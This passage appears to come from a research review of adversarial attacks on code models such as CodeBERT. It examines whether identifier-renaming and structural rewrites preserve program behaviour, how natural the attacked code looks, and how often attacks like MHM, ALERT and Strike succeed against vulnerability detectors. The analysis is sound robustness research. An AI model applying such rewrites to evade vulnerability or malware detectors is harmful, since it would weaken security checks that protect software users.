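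These are stored programs again, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their conclusions to fixed test sets. A fresh Strike attack on the fine-tuned models would probably succeed more often. *Vulnerable Code Search* has the opposite limitation, because its attack is fresh but uses the same method that generated the training examples. Neither 2026 study runs a fresh attack using a method absent from training.

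### Do the rewrites preserve behaviour?

A model's score under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case robustness only if every rewrite counted against the model is valid. If a rewrite changes the correct answer, the model may be marked wrong for a correct prediction, which makes the reported robustness too low. A weak search for attacks makes it too high, and the same figure can contain both errors.

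Some standard transformations preserve behaviour only under certain conditions. An added print statement changes a program's output, which matters if another program reads that output. Renaming a field is safe only if the name also changes in the declaration and everywhere else the field is used, including in other files. The datasets of Ramakrishnan and colleagues contain single methods, so they can't be used to check that the rest of the project still works. Renaming can also break code that uses reflection, which looks up a field at run time by a name stored as text. In Python, even renaming a parameter can break a caller that passes the argument by name, as in `find(target=x)`.

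These problems hardly affect method naming, because `indexOfTarget` remains a good name for a method that also prints a message. They are more serious in defect detection, where a faulty rewrite can change the correct answer.

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tested whether published transformations preserve program behaviour. They found 94 transformations in 28 publications and implemented 39 of them, using code shared by four research projects. They applied these to C and C++ functions from the Devign dataset and checked up to 20 results per transformation by hand. Of the 39 transformations, 23 changed the behaviour of at least one function.

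A single faulty result was enough to reject a transformation, so the 59% rejection rate is not the share of rewritten programs that were wrong. A transformation that fails on 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 functions, and one that fails on 1% has an 82% chance, so some of the 16 accepted transformations may also be unsafe.

Faulty rewrites are unlikely to fully explain the fragility of code models, though, because the 16 transformations that passed still changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases.

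Running the programs is a more direct check. Duan and colleagues put each rewritten function back into its source file, then compiled and ran both versions on the same inputs. About 88% of the cases gave a usable result, and in more than 98% of those the rewrite kept the original outcome, such as the same type of crash or the same normal output. Counting only those rewrites as successes lowered Strike's success rate against CodeBERT from 98.8% to 97.6%. Such tests can miss differences that appear only on untested inputs.

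There is also some doubt about which programs Duan and colleagues ran. They say the functions come from the C version of Juliet, whose test programs can be compiled and run. But their training, validation and test sets are exactly the same sizes as Devign's, and CodeBERT's accuracy and ALERT's success rate are also close to earlier Devign results. Devign consists of functions taken from large projects, which are much harder to run individually. Until this is clear, the check's percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

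A search can also reject invalid rewrites as it runs. *Auto-SPT* (2025) looks for the most damaging combination of transformations and requires that an equivalence checker accept the result. The reported score then depends on how reliable the checker is.

### Would a programmer write this code?

A rewrite can preserve a program's behaviour and still look nothing like normal code. Du and colleagues compared five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, another pre-trained code model, across three tasks. The table gives the attacks' average success rates.

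| Attack | How it changes programs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, accepted or rejected by trial | 57.8% |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important variables first | 38.8% |
| ACCENT | Names with similar embeddings | 36.4% |
| ALERT | Names that fit the context | 20.3% |
| StyleTransfer | Mainly structural edits and added statements | 12.1% |

Du and colleagues measured naturalness by the share of names and tokens changed, the number of characters edited, and the similarity between the CodeBERT embeddings of the original and altered programs. The two most successful attacks, MHM and WIR-Random, produced the least natural programs, and Du and colleagues conclude that attacks trade naturalness for success. The trade-off isn't strict, since ACCENT succeeded almost as often as WIR-Random with more natural names.

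Edit counts and similarity between CodeBERT embeddings are only indirect evidence of what programmers would write. A short, meaningless name can require fewer edits than a sensible long one, and the same attacks can fool CodeBERT itself. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) instead uses cross-entropy to measure how predictable code is. Its 11 transformations did not make programs less natural by this measure, but predictable code can still behave differently from the original.

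Human ratings are more direct. Duan and colleagues had 12 experienced programmers rate 330 pairs of original and attacked programs. Strike's edits scored well for naturalness. CODA's scored lower, probably because CODA copies code from unrelated programs.

How much naturalness matters depends on who makes the edits. MHM's success rate is relevant to a malware classifier even if the identifier names it picks look absurd, but it overstates the risk for a naming tool in an editor.
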